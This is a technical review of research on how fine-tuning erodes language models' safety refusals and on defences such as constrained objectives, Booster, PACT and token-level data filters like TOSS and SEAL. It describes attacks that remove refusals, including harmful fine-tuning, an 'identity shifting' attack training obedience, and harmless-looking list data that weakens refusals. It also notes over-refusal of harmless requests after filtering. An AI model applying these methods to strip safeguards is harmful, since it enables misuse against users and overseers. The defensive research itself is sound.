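Harmless fine-tuning doesn't always do this damage. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT went only from 1.8% to 2.0% after Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on Samsum. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 7.0% to 8.0% on the HarmBench safety test after fine-tuning on harmless news classification. Huang and colleagues found that training on film-review sentiment slightly raised the loss on harmful answers. That alone wouldn't rule out weaker refusals, because the average loss over whole answers could rise while the loss on their first tokens fell, but the share of harmful replies also barely changed.

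### Limiting how far the opening tokens move

If changes at the opening tokens are what breaks the refusals, then limiting those changes should preserve them. Qi and colleagues built a training objective to test this. Let $\Delta_t$ be the loss on token $t$ under the model in training, minus its loss under a frozen copy of the original aligned model. The objective replaces the usual loss on each token with

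$$\frac{2}{\beta_t} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta_t \Delta_t}\right)$$

where $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at that position. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by an adaptive weight,

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-\beta_t \Delta_t}}.$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so $\Delta_t = 0$, the weight is 1 and training on the token is unchanged. As the token's loss falls, $\Delta_t$ becomes negative and the weight shrinks. If the loss has fallen by 2 nats, the weight is 0.90 with $\beta_t = 0.1$, 0.54 with $\beta_t = 0.5$, and 0.04 with $\beta_t = 2$. A small $\beta_t$ gives nearly ordinary training, while a large one almost stops a token from becoming much more probable than it was under the aligned model. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, and used the ten-step warm-up.

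The objective needs no labels for harmful examples. On the 100 harmful examples, it reduced the attack success rate from 88.9% to 4.6% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 81.6% to 1.9% for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. An ablation on the Llama model separates the effect of the constraint from that of the warm-up. "Identity shifting" in the table is an attack that trains the model to present itself as absolutely obedient.

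| Training data | Ordinary (ASR, %) | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Samsum | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The constraint works much better with warm-up because its weight starts at 1. The first updates are therefore as large as in ordinary training, and they can break the model's refusals before the weight shrinks. Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the safety improvement comes from the constraint. That is fair for the harmful examples, but on Samsum the constraint alone barely improved safety, and nearly all of the improvement came from warm-up.

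With the constraint set to $\beta_t = 0.1$ at every token position, the attack success rate on harmful examples was 86.2%. Strengthening the constraint on only the first five tokens lowered the rate to 4.6%, which is good evidence that change at those positions matters. A useful further control would apply the same strong constraint to five later tokens instead. Setting $\beta_t = 2$ everywhere lowered the attack success rate to 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell to 2.1%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

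The targeted version reduces task performance much less, but it still lowers some scores. For the Llama model, the summarisation score fell from 51.7 to 50.1, the database score from 99.1 to 98.5, and GSM8K accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma's GSM8K accuracy did not fall.

Training a model to refuse partway through a response also helps, but less. When Qi and colleagues ran ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data on a Llama model that had been through their safety recovery training, the attack success rate reached 55.2%, compared with 88.9% without that training. The refusals held up much better under fine-tuning on Samsum, a harmless dataset, after which the rate was only 2.1%.

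### Constraining certain words instead of certain positions

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* selects tokens by identity, regardless of where they appear in a response. For each token in the vocabulary, it subtracts the base model's probability from the aligned model's and averages the difference over every position in the aligned model's safe replies. It calls the 50 tokens with the highest averages "safety tokens". The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also "or" and a comma, so the list contains tokens that are common in polite refusals as well as words that decline.

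The paper tested the list of safety tokens by changing their logits while Qwen2.5-7B answered harmful requests. Adding 5 to each logit cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas boosting random tokens resulted in a rate of 35.0%. Banning the safety tokens raised the rate to 41.5%, compared with 34.0% when random tokens were banned.

The paper infers that the model can't find other words to refuse with. The ban hardly supports this, since 58.5% of replies were still safe, compared with 66.5% before. The boost had a much larger effect, but adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 150 when the other logits stay the same. A reply stuffed with commas and "cannot" could then pass as safe because it is useless. Running the same boost on harmless requests would show how much of the effect comes from useless replies.

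The paper then reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K mixed with harmful examples. Over the epochs, the average probability of the safety tokens on harmful requests fell, and so did the share of safe replies. This correlation alone is weak evidence that one decline caused the other, because any two quantities that decline during the same training run will correlate. The two measures also partly overlap, since a model that stops refusing has to give less probability to the words it used to refuse with. The fall in probability could result from some deeper change in how the model treats the request.

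Holding the probabilities in place is a better test. PACT, the paper's fine-tuning method, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the model's distribution over the safety tokens departs from that of a frozen aligned model. The penalty gives more weight to tokens with larger differences between the aligned and base models. On a harmful training example, the frozen model also has the harmful answer in its context, so by the later tokens its predictions may no longer favour a refusal. PACT therefore mixes in a second prediction from the frozen model, made from the answer so far without the user's request. The share of this second prediction depends on how spread out the safety tokens' probabilities are, and it shrinks later in the response.

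The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when a tenth of the training examples were harmful. Each cell shows task accuracy, then the attack success rate on HarmBench, both in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Qi and colleagues' constraint | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.7 / 94.5 | 56.0 / 80.0 | 80.9 / 29.5 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 95.9 / 95.0 | 92.3 / 45.5 | 92.8 / 20.5 |
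| News topics (AGNEWS) | 89.9 / 95.0 | 89.3 / 45.5 | 89.1 / 13.5 |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 56.6% on GSM8K, so with the position-based constraint it learned nothing useful from the mathematics data and still lost most of its refusals. This is much worse than what Qi and colleagues reported for older models, possibly in part because PACT's experiments used a batch size of 2, at which a ten-step warm-up would cover only 20 examples. The effect on accuracy also depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly better on GSM8K with the position-based constraint than with ordinary fine-tuning.

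These experiments show that intervening on refusal-related probabilities can preserve refusals through training that would otherwise remove them. It is less clear whether the 50 tokens are the right ones. On the news task, penalising changes over the whole vocabulary gave an attack success rate of 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered it only to 69.0%, and weighting them lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from adding the prediction made without the user's request. Much of PACT's success may therefore come from a better reference signal. Constraining 50 random tokens with the same signal would help show whether the choice of tokens matters.

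With PACT, the loss on task data closely followed the loss in ordinary fine-tuning, but the loss on harmful data stayed higher throughout, so the model fitted the harmful answers less closely. The logits of the safety tokens at the first four positions still declined under PACT, though far more slowly than without it.

### Starting loss and rate of fall

Both constraints require control over the fine-tuning run. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service has that control, but a developer who publishes a model's weights gives it up. Other defences therefore try to prepare the model beforehand. Huang and colleagues' method, Booster, does this during safety training by minimising

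$$f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert \nabla h(w) \rVert}\right)\right]$$

where $w$ stands for the model's weights, $f$ is the loss on refusals and $h$ the loss on harmful answers. The bracket measures how much one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, of length $\alpha$, would reduce the harmful loss. For a small step it is approximately $\alpha \lVert \nabla h(w) \rVert$, so Booster penalises the steepness of the harmful loss and not its level.

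A higher starting loss on harmful answers doesn't guarantee that a model will be safer after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models, one with ordinary safety training and one trained with Booster, on data that was 10% harmful. The ordinary model started with the higher loss on harmful answers, but its loss then dropped drastically. Booster's loss fell slowly and was the higher of the two after 2,000 steps. With film reviews as the task and 1,000 training examples, the harmful response rate after fine-tuning was 33.7% for the ordinary model and 8.3% for Booster.

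Nguyen and colleagues' *Antibody* also looks for weights at which the harmful loss is nearly flat, but it aims to keep that loss high. An improbable token gets a push close to 1, so the gradient can be small at a high loss only if changes to the weights have little effect on the relevant logits. The training update is the same as Booster's except that its regularisation strength adapts at each step. *Antibody* also adds a second stage for fine-tuning services, which gives less weight to training examples that appear harmful according to the aligned model.

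Slowing the fall in loss on harmful responses does not stop it. With 500 fine-tuning examples, Huang and colleagues measured harmful response rates of 13.6% for ordinary safety training and 3.8% for Booster. With 2,500 examples, the rates were 75.3% and 50.9%. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested this weakness more broadly by applying six defences, including Booster, to four open-weight models and continuing the same harmful fine-tuning for longer than such evaluations usually do. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended almost as harmful as the undefended one.

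Some defences were weaker than others, and one kept harmfulness low on one of the models throughout. But the defences usually only delayed the rise in harmfulness, so a harmful-loss curve that stays flat during one test is poor evidence that it would stay flat afterwards.

Zloczower and colleagues also explain why an attack can fail even when the loss on harmful answers falls. Some defences deliberately make a model lose general ability as it learns harmful behaviour. The model then fits the harmful answers better but becomes too incoherent to be useful. In several runs, harmfulness rose only as capability fell. Researchers therefore need to track the loss on ordinary tasks as well as on harmful answers.

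### Learning and forgetting harmful examples

Retraining a damaged model on safe examples can reverse the process. In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned aligned models on a mixture of unsafe examples, safe examples and ordinary tasks, then trained them on safe examples alone. The models readily learned the unsafe behaviour from the mixture. Larger models learned social bias faster than smaller ones, but size made no such difference for toxic language. LLaMA-7B's bias score rose from 0.00 to 0.57 on the mixture and returned to 0.01 after the safety training. Its performance on a question-answering task fell from 82.4 to 75.7 during the safety training, so it also lost some useful learning.

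During safety training, the model forgot the unsafe examples faster and more thoroughly than the rest. Zhao and colleagues measured forgetting by how many words the model's answer shared with the training answer before and after this training. They did not measure loss, which can differ a great deal from word overlap. If the probability of a biased answer falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the safe alternative becomes the most probable, the written answer changes completely, while the loss on the biased answer rises by only 0.41 nats.

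The difference in forgetting vanished in the smallest model, which had 334 million parameters. It also vanished when the safe examples concerned a different kind of risk from the unsafe ones. The gradient may explain the second result. Training on a safe answer pushes down the alternatives in proportion to their probability, so it mostly affects a recently learned unsafe answer to a similar question. It affects answers about other subjects only indirectly, through shared weights. Zhao and colleagues used this pattern to build a filter that discards the training examples a model forgets most during safety training. The filter identified unsafe examples with F1 scores between 68.7 and 91.1, depending on the type of risk and how common the unsafe examples were.

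*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) followed individual safety-training examples through harmful fine-tuning and found that models forgot some more than others, and that the same examples were vulnerable whatever the proportion of harmful data. The average loss over all refusals could therefore look stable while a model becomes less likely to refuse requests on a few subjects. Recording the loss for each example or category would show this.

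Safety training can also make a model forget unsafe examples without erasing them. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly alternated 2,000 steps on the mixed data with 2,000 steps of safety training. Each round of safety training removed the bias, but it returned as soon as the unsafe examples did, and it grew stronger over the rounds. Two models can therefore behave equally well after safety training but differ greatly in how quickly they relapse. Briefly retraining a copy of each on unsafe examples and recording how fast the loss on harmful responses falls would measure that difference directly.

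## Choosing unsafe tokens to remove by comparing two models' losses

Developers can protect a model's refusals during fine-tuning by limiting how much the model changes or by removing harmful text from the training data beforehand. Datasets are often too large to check by hand, and one answer can mix useful and harmful material, so some methods score every token automatically and mask the worst ones. One method subtracts a token's loss under a model trained on harmful answers from its loss under a model trained on ordinary ones. This score works well on openly harmful text, but there is much less evidence that it identifies harmless-looking text that weakens refusals.

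### Masking the start of every answer

Fine-tuning changes a model's predictions most at the start of a response, so the simplest approach is to mask the first few tokens of every training answer. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested this with the first five tokens. The model's replies to HEx-PHI requests were safer than after ordinary fine-tuning, but its answers to everyday instructions were worse.

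One of their training examples, a multiple-choice question about a passage on winter driving, shows why. The full answer is "D: advise people about safe driving in winter". Masking five tokens hides the letter, which is the part the model most needs to learn.

Some tokens after the opening ones matter too. For each token in the training data, Li and colleagues computed the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the original aligned model and subtracted its divergence from a safety-degraded model, a copy fine-tuned on harmful answers. A high value means the fine-tuned model has moved away from the aligned model and towards the degraded one. The first few tokens had the highest values, but some later tokens also had high values, including words such as "crime" and words with no harmful meaning.

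### Why one model's loss is not enough

A filter that works at any position must score each token, and the loss under a single model is the obvious choice of score. The table gives invented probabilities for four training tokens under two models. The utility model was fine-tuned on ordinary answers, and the safety-degraded model was fine-tuned on harmful ones.

| Token | Probability, utility model | Probability, degraded model | Loss, utility model | Loss, degraded model | Difference |
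|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure", opening a harmful answer | 0.05 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| A digit in a telephone number | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| A comma | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| "Step", opening a worked solution | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.61 | −1.10 |

Subtracting the degraded model's loss from the utility model's loss separates "Sure" from the tokens that should stay. "Sure" scores 2.30, the telephone digit and the comma score zero because each is equally predictable under both models, and "Step", which the model should learn, scores below zero. Discarding the tokens with the highest loss under the utility model would also remove "Sure", but it would remove the telephone digit next, because no model could predict it. Discarding the tokens with the lowest loss under the degraded model would be worse, because it would remove the comma first.

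Selecting training data by comparing two models' losses is older than safety training. In 2010, Robert Moore and William Lewis chose training sentences for a specialised language model by comparing each sentence's loss under a model of the specialised domain with its loss under a model of general text. RHO-1, a 2024 pretraining method, applied a similar comparison to single tokens. For each token, it subtracts the loss under a reference model trained on high-quality text from the loss under the model being trained, then trains only on the tokens with the largest differences. Both methods select useful text, but a safety filter can use a deliberately bad reference model to find text to discard.

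### How TOSS scores and masks tokens

Li and colleagues call their version TOSS. It starts with two copies of the aligned model. They fine-tune one on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which gives the safety-degraded model, and the other on good examples of the intended task, which gives the utility model. They then run both models over the dataset they want to clean and score each response token:

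$$S_t = \ell_t^{\text{utility}} - \ell_t^{\text{degraded}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{degraded}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{utility}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A score of 2.30 means that the token is ten times as probable under the degraded model as under the utility model.

The score also equals the increase in loss from training on ordinary answers plus the decrease from training on harmful ones. Suppose the original aligned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.10, which is a loss of 2.30 nats. Training on ordinary answers raises that loss to 3.00, an increase of 0.69, and training on harmful answers lowers it to 0.69, a decrease of 1.61. The score is then 2.30. The original model's loss cancels out of the sum, so TOSS doesn't need to compute it.

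TOSS next ranks all the tokens in the dataset together, masks the top tenth, and fine-tunes the original aligned model on the remaining tokens. Masked tokens stay in the context, as prompts do. If TOSS masks only part of a harmful answer, the model still learns to produce the unmasked part.

TOSS ranks tokens instead of applying a fixed threshold, so it masks a tenth of them whether the dataset is full of harmful answers or contains none. In a clean dataset, it masks the tokens that most resemble the harmful reference data.

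### Results

Li and colleagues compared TOSS mainly with the earlier method from *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which removes whole examples. They used the same mixed dataset as *SEAL*, with 90,000 ordinary instructions and answers from SlimOrca and 22,000 potentially unsafe pairs from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model.

The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DSIR, another method in the comparison, selects whole examples whose short word sequences resemble those of a trusted dataset. TOSS-Pro is a version of TOSS that improves the degraded model in several rounds.

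| Method | Preferred on HEx-PHI (%) | Preferred on SlimOrca (%) | HEx-PHI replies without a refusal phrase (%) | HEx-PHI harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50 | 50 | 86.96 | 4.18 |
| Random tokens masked | 65.03 | 47.97 | 82.72 | 3.52 |
| DSIR | 60.83 | 53.81 | 73.03 | 4.37 |
| SEAL | 68.83 | 57.41 | 73.93 | 3.02 |
| TOSS | 87.54 | 68.37 | 54.54 | 2.72 |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.79 | 68.85 | 43.63 | 2.09 |

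The first two columns show how often GPT-4o preferred the model's reply to one from a model that had undergone ordinary fine-tuning on the whole dataset. GPT-4o preferred the TOSS model's reply on 87.54% of harmful requests. The comparison model is very unsafe, so a preferred reply can still be harmful.

The TOSS model failed to refuse more than half of the requests, as measured by a search for stock refusal phrases. That may overstate the harm, because the search could easily miss a safe reply in unusual words, such as the TOSS model's reply that began "Oh no, little one!" and suggested playing games instead. But some replies were plainly unsafe. When a user asked where to download a film illegally, the TOSS model listed ten sites, while the model with ordinary fine-tuning listed three.

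The result for random masking is another reason to be careful with preference rates. Removing a random tenth of the tokens raised the HEx-PHI preference rate to 65.03%, close to SEAL's 68.83%, even though 82.72% of the replies still had no refusal phrase. GPT-4o also preferred DSIR's replies to those from ordinary fine-tuning, although DSIR's had a slightly higher average harmfulness score. The evidence for TOSS is more convincing because TOSS did better than SEAL on all four measures.

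Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a rival group, have since confirmed much of this in *Two to Tango*. They reran both methods on the same dataset with three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they measured HEx-PHI preference rates of 85.36% for TOSS and 65.61% for SEAL. The gap was about as large on Qwen3-4B and roughly half as large on Gemma-3-1B.

Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues disagree about how often TOSS causes unnecessary refusals. Chen and colleagues found that models refused 10.4% of harmless requests after TOSS and 4.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues, using keyword matching on SlimOrca instructions, reported 0.95% for TOSS and 1.19% for ordinary fine-tuning. Both groups had a stake in the result, since Chen and colleagues were promoting their own method and Li and colleagues developed TOSS. A shared set of harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a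 better test than either comparison.

### Does the gain come from working with tokens?

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage over SEAL to finer selection, since TOSS can remove the harmful part of an example and keep the rest. To test this, they averaged the TOSS score over each response and discarded whole examples, which worked substantially worse than the token-level version. Masking the same share of tokens in every response also worked substantially worse, because a rule that masks ten tokens in every hundred leaves most of a harmful answer in place and damages a harmless recipe. Under the global ranking, TOSS masked much larger shares of harmful responses than of ordinary ones, and many ordinary responses lost almost nothing.

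The comparison with whole-example methods is less clear because the methods may not be able to remove the same share of the unsafe data. Li and colleagues set the discard rate at 10% for every method. SEAL therefore discards 11,200 of the 112,000 examples, which leaves at least 10,800 of the 22,000 potentially unsafe pairs. TOSS discards 10% of the tokens, which may cover much more of the unsafe data. If harmful answers were a quarter as long as ordinary ones, for instance, they would make up less than 6% of the response tokens, and TOSS could mask all of them.

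This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. TOSS beat SEAL at every discard rate that Li and colleagues tried, and Chen and colleagues gave all the selection methods the same token budget. SEAL's original experiments also discarded a fifth of the data, roughly the unsafe share, and the HEx-PHI preference rate was similar, at 69.29%.

However, Chen and colleagues' method, DualSelect, removes whole examples and performs about as well as TOSS. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DualSelect scored 84.88% on HEx-PHI, compared with 85.36% for TOSS. On a second safety test, it scored 91.08%, compared with 78.84% for TOSS. DualSelect also adds a correction from safe responses at every training step, so these scores don't isolate the effect of selection. But they show that a method can do well without picking out individual tokens.

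Another ablation used only one of the two reference models. Using only the degraded model improved safety but significantly reduced the quality of ordinary answers, while using only the utility model improved ordinary answers but not safety. One would expect this if harmful answers contain many tokens that are also needed for ordinary tasks.

### Improving the safety-degraded model

TOSS depends heavily on the safety-degraded model. Li and colleagues trained three such models for Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 1,300, 1,000 and 500 harmful examples. On HEx-PHI, GPT-4o preferred the results of TOSS to those of ordinary, unfiltered fine-tuning about 69%, 56% and 44% of the time, respectively. Ordinary fine-tuning was therefore preferred over TOSS when the degraded model was trained on only 500 examples.

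TOSS-Pro tries to fix this by finding more harmful examples in the dataset. It scores every token as before and works down the ranking. For each token, it adds the whole example containing that token to the harmful training set, until it has collected a fixed number of examples. It then trains the degraded model further on the enlarged set and scores the dataset again. After two rounds, the preference rates for the three starting models were 74.43%, 74.11% and 73.87%, so the quality of the initial model made little difference to the results.

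On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate rose from 87.54% with ordinary TOSS to 91.13% after one round and 93.79% after two. Adding random examples from the dataset instead gave 87.37%, so the improvement came from the selection, not just from more training. Applying the same procedure to the utility model did not help.

The improvement was less consistent on Llama-2-7B-Chat. TOSS-Pro raised the preference rate from 69.90% to 74.43%, but the share of replies without a refusal phrase also rose slightly, from 58.78% to 59.09%. TOSS-Pro could reinforce its own mistakes. If one odd token brings a harmless example into the harmful set, the degraded model trains on the whole example, which raises the scores of the example's other tokens. Checking a sample of the added examples by hand would show how often this happens.

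### Tests with other kinds of data

The main experiment's setup favours TOSS. The degraded model is trained on examples from the same Anthropic red-teaming data as the unsafe pairs in the dataset, and the utility model on examples from OpenOrca, the collection from which SlimOrca was distilled. The score measures how much more a token resembles one source than the other, and the sources differ in tone, length and authorship as well as in safety, so part of the filter's success may come from recognising an example's source.

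To test TOSS on unfamiliar material, Li and colleagues left privacy-related examples out of the degraded model's training and added harmful privacy examples from a different dataset to the data for filtering. TOSS still did well. Its HEx-PHI preference rate was 90.80%, and the share of replies without a refusal phrase fell from 87.57% to 53.03%. But the score averages over every kind of misuse in HEx-PHI. A better test would measure how many of the added privacy tokens TOSS masked, or how the model responded to privacy requests alone.

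TOSS also worked when the ordinary data was mathematics. With 45,000 mathematical examples and 11,000 harmful pairs (again from Anthropic's red-teaming data), it achieved a HEx-PHI preference rate of 93.18%, against 53.04% for SEAL. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 62.97%, compared with 58.59% after ordinary fine-tuning.

TOSS's advantage shrank when a larger share of the dataset was harmful. At harmful shares of 30%, 50% and 70%, TOSS's HEx-PHI preference rate stayed between 69% and 70%, while SEAL's ranged from 59.93% to 65.17%. If TOSS still masked only a tenth of the tokens, much of the harmful text would have remained.

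Li and colleagues showed that a selection made with Llama-3-8B-Instruct can be reused on smaller models with the same tokenizer. The benefit was smaller, with HEx-PHI preference rates of 69.87% on a 1B model and 66.89% on a 3B model. A model with a different tokenizer would need a new selection, because its tokens would not line up with the masks.

### Harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals

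Some training examples contain nothing harmful and still make a model less likely to refuse. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for them by estimating what training on each example would do to the loss on known harmful answers. If $z$ is a training example, $z'$ a harmful answer, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\eta$ the learning rate, then one training step on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ by approximately

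$$\eta\,\langle \nabla \ell(z;\theta), \nabla \ell(z';\theta) \rangle.$$

The reduction is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. He et al. computed these gradients over only the first ten response tokens and scaled them to the same length, because otherwise the method favoured short answers. They also tried comparing the model's internal representations of the examples, which takes less computation.

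To check the rankings, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 top-ranked examples and measured how often it gave explicitly harmful help. For Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, after they removed openly harmful material, the average attack success rate was 13.0% with 100 random examples, 66.5% with those chosen by gradient, and 71.0% with those chosen by representation. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the selected harmless-looking examples did about as much damage.

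Ranking examples only by their similarity to harmful examples worked poorly. The ranking worked only when He and colleagues also subtracted each example's similarity to safe answers to the same harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, after fine-tuning on the top or bottom 100 examples in each gradient ranking. Dolly is another instruction dataset.

| Ranking | Alpaca, top | Alpaca, bottom | Dolly, top | Dolly, bottom |
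|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to harmful answers | 46.6 | 53.1 | 4.9 | 47.9 |
| The same, minus similarity to safe answers | 66.5 | 3.8 | 53.3 | 17.5 |

When harmful answers were the only reference, the lowest-ranked Dolly examples were far more damaging than the highest-ranked ones. A single model's loss has a similar problem. Harmful answers share many features with all other answers, and subtracting those features requires a second reference.

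Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics. To test whether the format itself made the model less safe, He and colleagues rewrote the answers in 100 random examples as lists, which raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is strong evidence that the format matters, because the instructions stayed the same. The researchers suggest that such examples teach the model to open with something like "1." instead of an apology.

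A loss difference could easily miss this effect. The utility model predicts "1." well at the start of a shopping list, so the token probably gets a low TOSS score. But training on it may make "1." more likely at the start of an answer to a harmful request. TOSS scores a token by which reference model predicts it better, whereas the gradient method estimates how training on the token affects other answers.

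The evidence from TOSS fits this concern. Li and colleagues built a dataset without openly harmful answers by combining 90,000 SlimOrca examples with examples that He and colleagues had identified as damaging and 400 from the identity-shifting attack described earlier. On HEx-PHI, the preference rate was 55.75% for TOSS and 55.57% for SEAL, so TOSS's large advantage in the main experiment disappeared. TOSS did better on the other safety test, at 57.55% against 51.82%. Alternatively, the damaging examples may have been too few to do much harm among so many ordinary ones, which would leave little for any filter to recover. Reporting how many of the known damaging examples lost their opening tokens would help distinguish between the two explanations.

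Removing damaging examples can also reduce how much a model learns. When He and colleagues trained a model on 100 GSM8K problems, the attack success rate was 41.0% with randomly chosen problems and 19.4% with the problems their gradient method ranked safest. Accuracy was 18.4% before training and rose to 21.0% with the random problems, but only to 19.2% with the safest ones. These differences are small and noisy, but the model may simply have learned less from the safest problems.

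### Tracing unsafe answers back to training examples

Gradient similarity can also help clean a dataset. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes DABUF, which ranks training examples by their estimated influence on unsafe outputs and removes the top ones. Influence functions, the classical tool for this, estimate how a model's loss on a chosen output would change if a training example had more or less weight. DABUF estimates influence from the cosine similarity between gradients, which takes less compute.

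Long unsafe answers are a problem for this method because most of their tokens are ordinary language. The gradient of the whole answer mostly reflects those tokens, so the examples that match it are often harmless. For such cases, Pan and colleagues use a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, to pick out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples. People then check these by hand, and the confirmed ones become the reference set for ranking the remaining data.

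One test of DABUF used a dataset of 41,573 ordinary conversations, only 97 unsafe ones, and 127 in which a user made an unsafe request and the model responded safely. A filter that reacts to the topic of a request might also remove these 127, although they help teach a model to refuse. In tests of this kind, DABUF improved on existing detectors by up to 7.5% on a measure that combines precision and recall. The improvement was up to 44.1% for detecting gender bias, which the standard safety categories of a guard model may not cover.

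IF-Guide, a 2025 method for reducing toxicity, applies the idea to single tokens. It adapts influence functions to estimate how much each training token contributes to toxic output, then trains the model to suppress the tokens it identifies. Like He and colleagues' method, it can in principle flag a token whose meaning is harmless.

Guard models that classify text only by its meaning can't detect whether training on it will affect refusals. A good guard model should pass a packing list, for example, because it contains nothing unsafe. However, guard models don't need an extra reference model for each new task. STAR-DSS, another method from 2025, also makes them more precise by applying a guard model to successive partial versions of an answer. It can then reinforce the safe part and suppress the part where the answer becomes unsafe.

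### Learning a weight for each example

SEAL ranks examples by weights learned through bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The inner problem is to fine-tune a model on the weighted dataset. The outer problem is to find the weights that give the fine-tuned model the lowest loss on a separate set of safe answers. Shen and colleagues then keep the examples with the highest weights.

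The full version of SEAL adjusts each training example's weight using the difference between two models' losses on it. One model trains on the safe answers and the weighted data, and the other trains on the weighted data alone. If an example has a much higher loss under the first model, fitting it probably conflicts with fitting the safe answers, so SEAL lowers its weight. This loss difference is close to the TOSS score, except that the models and the example weights change together during training.

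The experiments used a version that drops the second model and so needs less memory. Shen and colleagues justify this by assuming that a large enough model could fit every example almost perfectly, which makes the second loss about zero. This leaves only the loss under a single model, which has the weakness described above. An example can lose weight because it conflicts with the safe answers or simply because it is hard to predict. This may be one reason SEAL did worse than TOSS, and running the full version on the same data would test that.

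Training on less data by itself also makes a model safer. Shen and colleagues found that fine-tuning Merlinite, a 7B model, on a random 20% of the examples improved the safety preference rate by 15.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Keeping the 20% that SEAL ranked highest improved it by 14.2 or 14.5 points, depending on which smaller model was used to train the weights. SEAL did better when both methods kept 80%, improving the rate by 15.7 or 19.1 points, compared with 5.0 for random selection. Tests of any filter that discards a large share of the data therefore need a control that keeps the same number of randomly chosen examples.

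SEAL helped little when the dataset had no openly harmful examples. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, its HEx-PHI preference rate was 52.58%, slightly below the 53.48% for random selection.

### The choice of reference examples

All these methods use examples or categories that someone chose in advance, and the choice affects what they find. He and colleagues needed only ten harmful answers to rank a whole dataset. When those answers were about illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca examples were requests for lists. When they were about hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit conversions. Training on either kind of example weakens refusals, but a filter built on one set of answers might keep many examples that a filter built on the other would remove.

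The choice of safe references also matters. In SEAL's main experiment, the "safe" set consisted of held-out SlimOrca answers, which are mostly ordinary help rather than refusals. A filter trained with such a set can learn to prefer text that looks like SlimOrca, which works well when the unsafe text comes from somewhere else. A harmful answer written in SlimOrca's style would be much harder to catch.

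Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the safe reference responses that their method uses to correct each training step, changing only those responses and keeping the selected training examples fixed. With a random set of references, the average preference rate on two safety tests was 80.83%. It rose to 87.98% when they chose references that the model currently predicted poorly and whose gradients conflicted with the current task. The best references also varied with the task data, so a fixed set that protects a model in one fine-tuning run may protect it less well in another.

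## What removing unsafe data or unsafe weights does to the loss

Masking unsafe tokens changes the reported training loss even if the model stays the same. Suppose a response has nine tokens with a loss of 1 nat each and one with a loss of 5, so the mean is 1.4. If a filter masks the high-loss token, the mean drops to 0.9 when the software still divides by all ten tokens, and to 1.0 when it divides by the remaining nine. Li and colleagues divide by all the response tokens in TOSS, their token filter, so masking can only lower the loss they would see during training.

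The two conventions can also disagree about whether the loss rises or falls. If the tenth token has a loss of 0.1, the mean starts at 0.91. Masking that token lowers the mean to 0.90 if the denominator stays at ten, and raises it to 1.00 if the denominator drops to nine. Removing whole examples causes a similar problem, because the curve then averages over different text. A shift in the training curve after data pruning is therefore no evidence that the model became safer or was damaged. To learn about safety, a researcher has to compute the loss on fixed sets of harmful responses, refusals and benign responses that neither training run used.

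### What data pruning should do to held-out loss

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an aligned model on a mixture of useful and harmful answers. If a filter works well, the three held-out losses should behave like this:

| Held-out responses | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Loss falls | Loss stays near its starting level |
| Refusals | Loss rises | Loss stays near its starting level |
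| Benign, from the intended task | Loss falls | Loss falls about as far |

Data pruning cannot directly raise the loss on harmful responses above its starting level. It only removes examples that would have lowered that loss, so the best outcome one can normally expect is that the aligned model keeps refusing harmful requests.

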